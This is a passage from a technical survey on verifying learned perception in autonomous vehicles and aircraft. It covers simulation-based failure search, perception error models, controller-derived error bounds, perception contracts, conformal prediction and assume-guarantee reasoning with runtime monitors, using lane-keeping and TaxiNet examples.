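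*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) maps a similar region while the car is driving. The program adds a hypothetical object at one place after another and checks whether the planner would act differently. The region changes with the car's speed and current action. If the car is already braking as hard as it can, the region is empty, because no added object would change its action. The program then processes the region at high resolution, along with the detections that led to the current action. This used about a quarter of the pixels and gave the same action as processing the whole image at high resolution in about 98 per cent of frames. The comparison does not account for objects that perception misses even at high resolution.

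### From collisions to limits on perception

In *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Singh, Hari and colleagues (2021) propose a way to turn a list of collisions into a requirement. Their simulator adds an error $\gamma_i$ to the car's picture of its surroundings at each time step $i$, before the planner receives it. For a driving scenario $\theta$, they define $\Gamma_\theta$ as the set of all error sequences $(\gamma_0, \dots, \gamma_T)$ with which the car still keeps a specified distance from everything else. They call the boundary of this set the *safe contour*. Perception and localisation meet the requirement if their errors stay inside it.

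Computing the contour exactly is infeasible because a ten-second scenario with ten steps a second and ten possible error sizes at each step has $10^{100}$ error sequences. Singh and colleagues therefore leave out physically impossible errors and objects that cannot collide with the car. They also expect a simulator that models only movement, without rendering images, to run 100 to 1,000 times faster.

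To narrow the search further, they suggest finding the largest tolerable error at each time step while keeping all the other errors at zero. These values can't serve as the requirement, because they don't account for errors that occur together. In the stopped-car example, missing the car in any single frame is harmless, so a requirement based on these values would permit a miss in every frame.

Singh and colleagues then turn the contour into fixed limits. Two of them restrict how far the car may misjudge its own position, lengthways and sideways. Three more are distances to the front, rear and side within which perception must detect objects correctly. Fixed limits are easy to test, but they have to be stricter than the contour. If the car can tolerate an error of two metres for one time step but only half a metre throughout, the fixed limit has to be half a metre. The paper contains no experiments,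 so it does not show whether any existing detector could meet these limits.

*CODEI* (Milojevic, Zardini and colleagues, 2025) derives the detection area more directly. A motion planner repeatedly checks whether particular places are free. *CODEI* records these checks in simulation and requires perception to detect objects wherever they could affect these checks. Perception is good enough at a given position if its rates of missed and false objects, measured on real sensor data, stay below thresholds that engineers still have to choose.

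### Perception error models

Many of these simulations skip the images altogether. A *perception error model* takes the true state of the simulated world and returns what perception might have reported. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write this as

$$\text{PEM}(W) \approx W + \mathcal{E},$$

where $W$ is the list of real objects and $\mathcal{E}$ the error. The model can remove objects or invent them, give them the wrong class, shift their positions, and make any of these errors last. Engineers can choose the errors by hand or fit the model to a real detector's mistakes.

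In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) explain that such a simulation does not need realistic images, because the simulated perception only has to fail as often as the real one would in the same situation. They trained a small neural network to predict whether YOLOv3, a common detector, would find a given vehicle in the KITTI dataset. Its inputs were the vehicle's type, position and orientation, and how much of it was hidden.

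The network's predictions were not much better than assuming the same detection probability for every vehicle. Its prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, was 0.226, compared with 0.260 under that assumption. The network could not account for weather, time of day or reflections on the road, because KITTI's labels do not include them. It also could not produce false objects, because the researchers trained it only on vehicles that were really there. Their simulations therefore could not include a car being hit from behind after braking for an object that did not exist.

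### Six kinds of error at an intersection

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) reports 18,356 simulations of an automated car crossing a one-way street without traffic lights, while five cars with right of way approached at up to 54 km/h. In 9,661 of the runs, the simulator injected one of six kinds of error, including phantoms, between perception and control. About 1 per cent of the runs without an injected error ended in a collision. Overall, injection roughly tripled the odds of a collision.

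| Error | Odds of a collision, relative to runs without injection |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 |
| Blind region | 4.92 |
| Rotated view | 2.52 |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 |
| Delay | 1.81 |
| Wrong distance | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

These averages combine errors with very different effects. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision, but a delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect. Rotating the view 25 degrees to the right raised the odds to 7.23 times the baseline, but rotating it to the left had no significant effect. Errors that hid the first crossing car or added a phantom in its place raised the odds about sixfold, while the same errors involving the third car lowered them to about a quarter of the baseline. Nascimento and colleagues think different starting speeds or positions would probably change this result.

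The experiment does not show that perception can safely be up to 0.29 seconds late, because a delay with no statistically significant effect may still be unsafe. The experiment was also less sensitive to rare errors than its size suggests. Errors with a probability of 1 or 5 per cent had no significant effect on collisions, while a probability of 50 per cent multiplied the odds of a collision by 8.5. But for errors that lasted a whole run, the program decided once, at the start, whether to inject one, so at 1 per cent about 99 in 100 of these runs contained no error.

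This makes another of their results hard to explain. With an error probability of 1 per cent, the average smallest distance to another car was 1.62 metres shorter than in the baseline runs, a slightly larger drop than the 1.52 metres measured with a probability of 25 per cent. If most of the runs with permanent errors at 1 per cent were free of errors, the errors can hardly have caused such a large change. These runs probably differed from the baseline runs in some other way, so comparisons between kinds of error are more reliable than comparisons with the baseline.

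### Searching for rare failures

Random simulations rarely produce a crash if perception is fairly good. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector that misses an obstacle in 1 per cent of images and causes a crash only if it misses the obstacle for a full second. At 20 images a second, with independent misses, the probability of 20 misses in a row is $0.01^{20} = 10^{-40}$.

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely way a system can fail. In Lee's *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), a program chooses a disturbance at each time step of a simulation. It receives a reward for causing a failure, and a higher one if the disturbances are likely. Reinforcement learning improves its choices over many simulations. Lee used the method to find likely near-collisions between aircraft using a prototype collision-avoidance system. *How Do We Fail?* (2022) applies it to perception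 in cars by disturbing recorded sensor data.

The most likely failure may be of little use to engineers. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the search tends to produce collisions that no car could have avoided, and to keep finding the same kind. A pedestrian running into the side of a car that has already stopped would be one example. When the researchers added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found more varied failures.

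A single failure also does not show how often failures occur. To estimate that, Innes and Ramamoorthy used *importance sampling*, which makes errors more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ ends in a crash}] \; \frac{p(\tau_i)}{q(\tau_i)}.$$

Here $p(\tau_i)$ is the probability of run $i$ under the perception error model, and $q(\tau_i)$ is its probability with the more frequent errors. In the test, one car followed another at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind, until the front car braked abruptly. A gap of less than 2 metres counted as a crash.

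In 10,000 ordinary simulations, the car never crashed, which shows with 95 per cent confidence that the crash probability in the simulator is below about 3 in 10,000. Ten rounds of 100 simulations then showed at which distances to make misses more common. In the final 100 simulations, the car crashed 52 times, which gave an estimated crash probability of about $5 \times 10^{-15}$.

This estimate depends heavily on how the researchers chose the extra errors. When they made the detector miss half of all obstacles, the car crashed in 77 of 100 runs, but the estimate was $2.6 \times 10^{-48}$, smaller by 33 orders of magnitude. The standard error was less than a fifth of that estimate, so the result looked precise. Nearly all of those crashes involved sequences of misses that were extremely unlikely under the error model, and the runs did not include the more likely sequences.

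Even the better estimate assumes that misses are independent once the vehicle's type, position and visibility are known. As in the stopped-car calculation, a few cars that the detector always misses would matter more than everything else, and no sampling method can correct for an error that the model leaves out.

### Real images and new planners

Rendering images would let engineers test the actual detector instead of a model of its errors, but detectors may behave differently on rendered images than on real ones. Piazzoni and colleagues cite tests in which detectors trained on synthetic images did poorly on real ones, and vice versa. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) compares extensive simulations with two tests in which a real car approached a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 25 mph, the car's perception system failed to detect the sign in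 time, as it had in some of the simulations. The paper concludes that the simulations accurately reflect real conditions. Two tests can show that the same kind of failure happens on a real road, but not that it happens as often or at the same distance as in the simulations.

The results also apply only to the planner in the simulation. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that one planner may cope well with false objects but badly with wrong classes, while another does the opposite. Pham Cong and Luong found that the same change in perception could help one planner and harm another. Engineers therefore have to repeat the search after updating the planner, even if the detector is unchanged. Lee's method has a version for such updates that searches for situations where the new software fails and the old software does not.

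## Error bounds from the safety margin of the controller

If engineers can describe the vehicle's movement and its controller with equations, they can calculate how large a perception error the controller tolerates. Simulation can reveal errors that cause a crash, but it cannot prove that smaller errors are safe.

Suppose a camera estimates how far a car is from the centre of its lane. The true offset is $x$, the estimate is $x + e$, and once a second the controller steers back by a fraction $k$ of the estimated offset. Wind and slopes in the road add a disturbance $w$:

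$$x^+ = x - k(x + e) + w, \qquad |w| \le W.$$

Here $x^+$ is the offset one step later, and the requirement is that the car stays within a distance $B$ of the centre. The equation is the same as $x^+ = (1-k)x - ke + w$. In the worst case all three terms push the car the same way, so for $k$ between 0 and 1 the car stays within the band if

$$(1-k)|x| + k|e| + W \le B.$$

This is hardest to satisfy at the edge of the band, where $|x| = B$. There it becomes

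$$|e| \le B - \frac{W}{k}.$$

With $B = 0.5$ m, $k = 0.2$ and $W = 0.04$ m, the bound is 0.3 m. If the estimate is never wrong by more than that, the band is an *invariant set*, meaning that the car never leaves it once inside.

The bound depends heavily on the controller. It is only 10 centimetres with $k = 0.1$ and zero with $k = 0.08$, because the disturbance alone can then hold the car at the edge. A larger $k$ allows larger errors in this model, but too large a value would make a real car swing from side to side because its steering responds with a delay.

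### A bound that depends on position

The same inequality gives a separate bound for each offset:

$$|e| \le \frac{B - W - (1-k)|x|}{k}.$$

| True offset | Largest error allowed in both directions | Estimates that keep the car in the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 2.3 m | −2.3 to 2.3 m |
| 0.25 m | 1.3 m | −1.05 to 3.55 m |
| 0.4 m | 0.7 m | −0.3 to 4.3 m |
| 0.5 m | 0.3 m | 0.2 to 4.8 m |

The uniform bound of 0.3 m applies the limit for the edge across the whole lane. It would reject a network whose errors reach half a metre in the middle of the lane, where the car can tolerate more than four times as much. It is also the same for errors in either direction. At the edge, the car stays in the band if it greatly overestimates its offset, because it steers back towards the centre and beyond, but it may not steer back enough if it underestimates the offset by more than 0.3 m.

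The car can tolerate the larger errors only briefly. Suppose it starts at the centre and its estimate is always wrong by 1 metre in the same direction. Even without wind, its offset grows to 0.2, 0.36, 0.49 and then 0.59 metres, so it leaves the band on the fourth step. The bound shrinks as the car approaches the edge, and the third error already exceeds it.

Control engineers call this relationship between errors and movement *input-to-state stability*. In a system with this property, bounded errors push the state only a bounded distance off course, small errors only a small distance, and the effect of a bad starting position fades. In the example, the car eventually stays within $\max|e| + W/k$ of the centre. Setting that distance equal to $B$ gives the uniform bound again.

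### Staying close to the training data

A network's errors usually grow when its images differ from the training data. This can start a vicious circle, in which an error moves the car to an unfamiliar position, the images become less familiar, and the next error is larger. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, work out when this circle stays under control. They assume that engineers know the system's equations of motion and that these are linear. The argument combines two inequalities:

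$$E \le R_0 + S D, \qquad D \le D_0 + G E.$$

$E$ is the largest perception error during a run and $D$ the largest distance from the training data. $R_0$ is the largest error on the training data itself, and $S$ is how fast the error grows with distance from it. $D_0$ is the distance the system would reach with perfect perception, and $G$ is how strongly the controller turns perception errors into movement. If $SG < 1$, the two inequalities together give

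$$D \le \frac{D_0 + G R_0}{1 - SG}.$$

The result must also be smaller than the radius within which $S$ is valid.

In the lane example, $G$ is 1. Suppose all the training images come from the lane centre, perception errors there reach 0.1 m, and the disturbance alone can move the car 0.2 m. If $S = 0.3$, the car stays within 0.43 m of the centre and meets the requirement. If $S = 0.5$, the formula guarantees only that the car stays within 0.6 m, which is too far to meet the requirement. The team could fix this by also recording images up to 0.2 m to either side, without needing a better network architecture. Perception errors could then take the car at most 0.2 m beyond the nearest training image, so it would stay within 0.4 m of the centre.

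Dean and colleagues estimate $S$ by taking extra samples around each training point and recording the steepest increase in error. They add a margin for positions between the samples, but it depends on a smoothness constant that nobody knows for a real camera and network. If a lane detector switches from the painted line to a seam in the asphalt, its error jumps, and no moderate value of $S$ is large enough to bound the jump.

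The team tested the method on images from the CARLA driving simulator, with a simplified model of movement instead of real car dynamics. Standard controllers drove the system away from the training data until perception failed, while controllers that satisfied the new condition kept the system close to that data. A follow-up, *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020), gives the network a single error bound that holds only inside a fixed region, so the controller must also keep the system in that region.

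### Barrier functions that allow for error

Many vehicles do not have linear equations. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, handle a wider class with a *barrier function* $h(x)$, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. Let $a(x)$ be the rate at which $h$ changes when the controller does nothing, and $b(x)$ the effect of the control input $u$ on that rate. With perfect perception, the controller must choose $u$ so that

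$$a(x) + b(x)u \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases from there. The system may therefore move quickly towards the boundary while it is far away, but it must stop approaching when it gets there.

A controller with a camera has only an estimate $\hat{x}$, which may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$. The *measurement-robust* condition subtracts the most that this error could matter:

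$$a(\hat{x}) + b(\hat{x})u - \varepsilon\,(L_a + L_\alpha + L_b\|u\|) \ge -\alpha(h(\hat{x})).$$

The constants $L_a$, $L_b$ and $L_\alpha$ limit how fast $a$, $b$ and $\alpha(h)$ can change between neighbouring states. The error term grows with $u$, because a strong command can do more harm if it is based on the wrong state. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the condition reduces to the original one.

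Engineers can also use the condition to derive a requirement on perception. A suitable command exists in every safe state if the error stays below

$$\varepsilon(x) < \max\left\{ \frac{\|b(x)\|}{2L_b},\; \frac{a(x) + \alpha(h(x))}{2(L_a + L_\alpha)} \right\}.$$

Perception therefore does not need to be as accurate where the controls strongly affect safety, or where the system would stay safe without them.

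This limit also determines where a team needs training data. Dean and colleagues use a simple error model, $L\gamma + \sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training samples within a distance $\gamma$ of the current state. In the lane example, suppose $L\gamma$ is 0.1 m and $\sigma$ is 2 m. The network then needs more than 100 samples near the edge of the band, where the limit is 0.3 m, but only one at the centre. Recordings of human drivers have the opposite distribution, because people mostly keep to the middle of the lane.

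In a simulation, the team balanced a Segway using a camera and an estimator trained on 800 labelled images. The ordinary controller let the Segway leave its safe set, but the robust one kept it inside. The robust controller assumed errors of at most 0.2, and the largest error in its run was 0.201, so strictly speaking the guarantee did not apply to that run. The theory also assumes that every image determines the state uniquely, which is false if, for example, a truck hides the lane markings.

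### Perception contracts

Dean and colleagues mostly build a new controller around the errors. If the controller already exists, engineers can use a *perception contract*, a map $M$ from each true state to the set of estimates that perception may return there. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, introduced the approach, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it by two conditions:

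- **Conformance:** in every state and every environment in a stated range, the network's actual output lies in $M(x)$.
- **Correctness:** the system meets its requirement whichever estimates from $M(x)$ the controller receives.

The last column of the lane table is a contract of this kind, and in Jackson and Zave's terms it is the specification. Only conformance involves the network. The correctness condition contains no images, so engineers can prove it with ordinary tools for checking software and equations.

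Hsieh and colleagues applied this to LaneNet, a lane-detection network, in a simulated electric car. They divided the car's possible states into small regions and, in each one, fitted a linear formula to the network's estimates to give the centre of the permitted set. They then used an optimiser to find the estimate nearest the centre that would break the invariant, and set the radius just below that distance. They also checked the result against the controller's C code with the program CBMC, since code can differ from the equations it implements.

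Fitting the centre matters because the network's estimates were biased, by different amounts in different regions. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) also points out that textbook sensor noise has no such bias. A contract centred on the true value would have to use part of its radius to cover the bias.

These contracts are correct by construction, but the network does not always satisfy them. In some conditions more than 90 per cent of its estimates fell inside the permitted sets, but in parts of the state space the match was poor. Hsieh and colleagues attribute the poor match to their strict invariant, which required the tracking error never to grow from one step to the next. A car can stay in its lane while that error briefly grows, so an estimate outside the contract isn't necessarily dangerous.

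### Landing an aircraft and flying through gates

Li and colleagues start from the network instead. Their algorithm, DaRePC, samples states and lighting conditions, runs the perception system on them and fits a contract that contains a chosen share of the estimates. It then computes every state the vehicle could reach under that contract. If all these states satisfy the requirement, the algorithm stops. If some do not, it divides the starting positions into smaller sets, removes some environments and fits a new contract. If at some moment every reachable state violates the requirement, it reports a counterexample.

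In the first study, a simulated aircraft approached a runway from 2.3 kilometres away. A neural network marked key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turned them into the aircraft's position and orientation. In the second study, a simulated drone flew through a series of gates, using a camera and a filter that combined successive images.

| | Landing | Drone gates |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions varied | Brightness, sun angle | Brightness, fog |
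| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Estimates inside the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Safe runs in accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Safe runs in rejected conditions | 2 of 10 | 1 of 20 |

In the landing study, glare from a low sun hid the key points when brightness was close to normal and the sun was at about 14 to 23 degrees to the runway. At the same angles, the system worked reliably in dimmer surroundings because the sun made up for the missing light. An engineer who tested brightness and sun angle separately would probably have excluded those dim conditions as well. For a wider range of starting positions, the algorithm found a counterexample, and all 30 simulations from it violated the requirement.

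### Checking a contract by sampling

Li and colleagues measured conformance on samples because their perception systems are far too large for a network verifier. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) likewise describes traditional verification tools as too demanding for realistic networks. Some researchers replace the camera with an image generator. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), Estornell, Jung and Everett construct a map from states to images whose outputs they can bound mathematically. Sampling is more common because it needs no model of the images.

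Pai used Hoeffding's inequality to calculate a test size. Under the one-sided version, a team needs about 34,500 samples to be 99.9 per cent sure that the true conformance is at most one percentage point below the measured value. Li and colleagues used 40,000 samples for the landing system. Strictly, the inequality applies only if the team fixes the contract before drawing the samples, but DaRePC fits the contract to the same samples. Li and colleagues checked the contract separately in 30 later simulated landings, and 98.6 per cent of the estimates lay inside it.

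The proof covers a landing only if every estimate conforms, so even 98.6 per cent is well short of enough. Each landing had about 1,000 estimates, of which about 14 on average fell outside the error bounds. All 30 landings still met the requirement, and 29 stayed within the computed set of reachable states, so most of these violations were harmless. This evidence comes from testing rather than from the proof, and 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent.

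The percentage also applies only to the mix of states and lighting in the sample. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a change in this mix after deployment would invalidate their guarantee. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore adds a separate step that tests whether the guarantee still holds in the deployment environment.

### Correcting perception with a contract

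A contract starts from the true state, which is unknown when the car is on the road. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) invert the map by computing, for each estimate, the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these were the true state. In the lane example, with an error of up to 0.3 m, a car estimated to be 0.1 m to the right could be anywhere from 0.2 m left to 0.4 m right. The controller would steer as if the car were 0.4 m to the right.

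*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) used an earlier version of the idea to land a quadcopter on a pad. The quadcopter computed an ellipsoid that should contain the pad, flew only as far as the ellipsoid's surface and, when necessary, took a more accurate measurement from there.

Miao and colleagues tested their correction on simulated cruise control and lane keeping, combining three tracks, three steering controllers and six kinds of weather. All 54 combinations were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with real detectors. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and increased driving times by only 2.8 per cent on average.

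In the remaining 12 cases, the true state was sometimes outside the computed set. Miao and colleagues trained a neural network to compute these sets, and on test data 91.2 per cent of them contained the true state. The controller also seems to matter, because the correction made all 15 unsafe combinations safe with one steering controller but only 6 of 15 with another, although both used the same network to compute the sets.

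### Bounds for a whole run

A conformance rate for single estimates has the same weakness as the error rates in earlier sections, because errors cluster. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by treating each run as one sample. *Conformal prediction* takes the largest error from each recorded run and sorts these values. If a new run comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among them. With 1,500 recorded runs, it therefore stays below the 1,426th smallest value with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This holds however the errors within a run depend on each other.

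A single bound would again waste margin where perception is accurate. Geng and colleagues divide the states into regions, each with its own bound and its own share $\alpha_i$ of the permitted failure probability $\alpha$. Since the shares add up to $\alpha$,

$$\Pr\left[\,|e_t| \le H(x_t) \text{ for all } t \le T\,\right] \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $H(x)$ is the bound for the region that contains $x$. A reachability tool then computes all the states the system could reach with errors up to $H(x)$. With probability at least $1 - \alpha$, the real system stays inside this set for the whole run.

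In *Mountain Car*, a standard problem in which a weak car must climb a hill, using seven regions made the reachable sets 21 per cent smaller in total than the best result from an existing method whose bounds vary with time. With only two regions, the sets were much larger than that result. Computing the sets took 256 hours with seven regions, compared with 48 hours for the existing method.

The gain was much smaller for a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that used lidar to drive around a corner. The total area of the reachable sets fell from 2.469 to 2.456 square metres, and the guaranteed distance from the wall rose from about 20 to 21 centimetres.

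The guarantee holds only if new runs use the same controller as the recorded runs and have the same distribution of starting positions and perception errors. The team therefore has to record new runs after changing the controller. The 95 per cent is also an average over all runs, so the guarantee would still hold if perception always failed from 4 per cent of the starting positions.

A 95 per cent chance of staying within the computed set is far too low for road vehicles. The racing car's runs last five seconds, so it could leave the set 36 times in an hour of driving, though it would not hit a wall every time. Lowering the failure probability to one in a million would require at least 999,999 recorded runs, and more with several regions.

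### Missed objects and unattainable bounds

All of these bounds assume that perception returns an estimate. In one of Miao and colleagues' simulated scenes, the detector misses the vehicle ahead in bad weather. The controller then has no estimated distance to correct, and if it treats the missing detection as a clear road, no finite bound applies to the error.

A contract can permit "nothing detected" as an output only where the car would be safe without seeing the object, such as when a stopped vehicle is far beyond the braking distance. At closer range, a single missed frame would violate the contract even though a tracker could easily fill the gap, so the contract has to cover the tracker as well. *Pacti* (2023), a tool for calculating with contracts, instead specifies a detector by its rates of correct detection. Engineers combine the vehicle's safety contract with the contract for its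 controllers, and the tool computes what the detector must still guarantee. The resulting requirement is on probabilities, which again doesn't specify whether the misses cluster.

A worst-case bound can also be stricter than any real network can satisfy. Suppose a lane detector makes independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. In the example at the start of this section, its error exceeds the 0.3 m bound about ten times an hour. But these errors largely cancel out. Even if the wind always pushes at full strength, the car's offset averages 0.2 m with a standard deviation of 0.033 m, so the edge of the band is nine standard deviations from that average.

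Suppose another detector is always wrong by 0.35 m in the same direction. Its error exceeds the bound by only 0.05 m, but with the same wind the car can settle 0.55 m from the centre, outside the band. To accept the first detector and reject the second, engineers need a condition on sequences of errors. They can express this condition with automata, which are models that move between a finite number of states.

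## Computing the weakest condition on perception that keeps the system safe

The two lane detectors differ in how their errors follow one another, which a bound on single errors cannot capture. An automaton can distinguish the detectors because its current state records what has happened so far. An algorithm can derive this automaton from a model of the controller and the vehicle, without using the network or any images, so engineers do not have to write it by hand.

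Stating the condition on perception explicitly is useful in itself. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) surveys the assumptions behind research on machines controlled by software and finds that assumptions about perception appear less often with safety guarantees than with claims about feasibility or performance. Many safety analyses therefore apparently take accurate sensing for granted.

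### Splitting the proof in two

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, divide the system into two parts. $M_1$ consists of the controller and the vehicle's dynamics, and $M_2$ of the camera and the network. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* connects them through an assumption $A$:

$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P \rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}, M_2, A \rangle}{\langle \text{true}, M_1 \parallel M_2, P \rangle}$$

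The triple $\langle A, M, P \rangle$ means that any system that contains $M$ and satisfies $A$ also satisfies the requirement $P$. "True" stands for no assumption, and $\parallel$ means the two parts run together. If the controller and dynamics are safe under $A$, and the camera and network satisfy $A$, the whole system is safe.

The assumption $A$ has the same role as a perception contract, but it can also depend on what perception reported earlier. If engineers guess $A$, their guess may rule out safe networks. The *weakest assumption* avoids this because it rules out only what would endanger the system.

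### The algorithm on a car with three positions

Suppose a car can be at the left, centre or right of its lane, and starts in the centre. At each step the network reports one of these positions. The controller steers right if the network reports "left", steers left if it reports "right", and goes straight if it reports "centre". Steering moves the car by one position, so steering left from the left position takes it out of the lane.

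The algorithm has four steps:

1. Combine the controller, the dynamics and the negated requirement into one automaton, in which every violation leads to an error state. The network may report anything at this stage. A car at the left can therefore receive the report "right", steer left and reach the error state.
2. Propagate the error state backwards. Once the network has reported "right" in this situation, it gets no further chance to keep the car in the lane, so the algorithm marks the report itself as the error.
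3. Determinise the automaton, so that each sequence of visible events leads to exactly one state. If a sequence could end either safely or in an error, the algorithm counts it as an error.
4. Permit all sequences that the controller and dynamics can never produce, since they do no harm. Then delete the error state and every transition into it.

The remaining automaton is $A$. If it includes the true positions, it forbids the network only from reporting "right" when the car is at the left, or "left" when the car is at the right. When the car is in the centre, the network may report anything.

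Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that for every possible $M_2$,

$$M_2 \models A \iff M_1 \parallel M_2 \models P,$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies". The assumption therefore admits exactly the perception behaviours that keep the system safe.

The theorem guarantees that the real system is safe only if the model $M_1$ describes that system accurately. In the three-position car example, a network that always reports "centre" satisfies $A$, because the modelled car never drifts when it goes straight. A real car would drift, and with this network it would eventually leave the lane.

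### Monitors without the true position

Engineers can also use the assumption as a *runtime monitor*, a program that stops the system when the automaton rejects the network's outputs. The car does not know its true position, so Păsăreanu and colleagues compute another version of $A$ that refers only to the estimates.

This loses nothing for the three-position car if its starting position is known. If the network reports "left" in the centre, the car moves to the right. The monitor can then forbid another "left" until a report of "right" has brought the car back. In effect, the monitor calculates the position from the steering commands.

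If the car may start in any of the three positions, the monitor can permit neither "left" nor "right", because the car might be on the opposite side. Only "centre" is safe, and that report leaves the position as uncertain as before. The monitor would stop a car at the left whose network correctly reports "left", while a monitor that also received the true position would let it continue. Without the true position, a monitor has to forbid every report that is dangerous in at least one situation that fits the earlier reports. Gusts of wind would create the same uncertainty after every step. In some systems, no sequence of estimates is provably safe, so the monitor would permit nothing.

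### Taxiing along a centre line

The team applied the algorithm to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the taxiway's centre line and its angle to that line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres and 35 degrees. With three positions and three headings, the model of the controller and dynamics has 99 states, and the estimates-only assumption has 7. With 101 positions, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and computing the assumption took 82 seconds on a laptop. The network's size does not affect the computation because the algorithm does not analyse the network.

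The monitor has seven states because the modelled aircraft, which starts in a known state and meets no wind, can reach seven combinations of position and heading. With one state for each combination, the monitor calculates the aircraft's position from the commands, as in the three-position car. It also has the same weakness, because it allows the network to report "centred and straight" forever, even if a slope is slowly carrying the real aircraft off the taxiway.

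The version with true states yields *local specifications*, which are rules for single images. For example, if the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the line and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right, it has to turn left. The network may report either the true state or one of two incorrect states, "centre, pointing right" and "right, pointing straight", because the controller turns left for all three. The other six outputs lead to a violation. A network that meets every local specification also satisfies $A$, and engineers can test these rules on labelled images without recording sequences.

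### Confusion matrices in place of the camera

Nobody has proved that the camera and network satisfy the assumption, so the rule does not establish that the aircraft is safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues call a formal check infeasible because the network is too complex and the camera and its surroundings are too hard to model mathematically. Without a proof, engineers can only estimate how often perception will fail.

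*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this by replacing the camera and network with a table. The team ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and counted how often it gave each estimate $\hat{s}$ in each true state $s$. These counts $C(s,\hat{s})$ form a *confusion matrix*, and dividing each row by its total gives probabilities:

$$\alpha(s,\hat{s}) = \frac{C(s,\hat{s})}{\sum_{s'} C(s,s')}.$$

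With five position intervals and three headings, TaxiNet chose the correct position in 62.39 per cent of images and the correct heading in 69.99 per cent. Its heading errors were very uneven:

| True heading | Images | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

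These probabilities, the controller and the dynamics together form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The program PRISM can then calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps.

The same probabilities show how demanding the local specifications are. If position and heading errors are independent, as the model assumes, TaxiNet reports the exact state in only 31 per cent of images of an aircraft at the right and pointing right, and one of the three permitted states in 74 per cent. The specification is much more lenient than requiring the exact state, but the network still violates it in about a quarter of these images. In the three-position model, each violation immediately takes the aircraft off the taxiway or turns it beyond 35 degrees.

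A monitor would have to stop such an aircraft very often. The team found that the probability of a stop approaches 1 over long periods, though more slowly for a more accurate network. In the three-position model with the error rates above, the first stop comes after about 15 steps on average.

To reduce errors, Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check on the network's internal activity, which 82.1 per cent of the images passed. Among these, accuracy rose to 65.78 per cent for position and 76 per cent for heading. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it stops retrying after ten failures in a row. In the model, the chance of ten failures in a row is $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million, but this again assumes that successive images are independent.

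The counts also give only estimates of the true probabilities. The team calculated confidence intervals for the result, but could not get beyond a horizon of four steps within two hours of computing. It also left out every error that did not occur in the test images, although an error absent from 398 images could still have a probability of up to 0.75 per cent.

### Do errors depend only on the current state?

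The Markov chain draws a new estimate at each step, using only the aircraft's current position and heading. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) show in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that lighting also affects accuracy. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25 per cent on bright images and 53.87 per cent on dark ones. The researchers built a separate confusion matrix for each lighting condition and combined stretches of 20 steps. The aircraft started centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9.

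| Lighting | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Drawn again at every step | 0.307 |

The last row shows the original method, which pools all the images. The pooled model is fairly accurate on average. The accuracies imply that about 57 per cent of the images were dark, so if the light stayed the same throughout each run, the average would be about 0.33. For any particular run, however, the pooled figure is ten times too high in bright light and little more than half the correct value in the dark.

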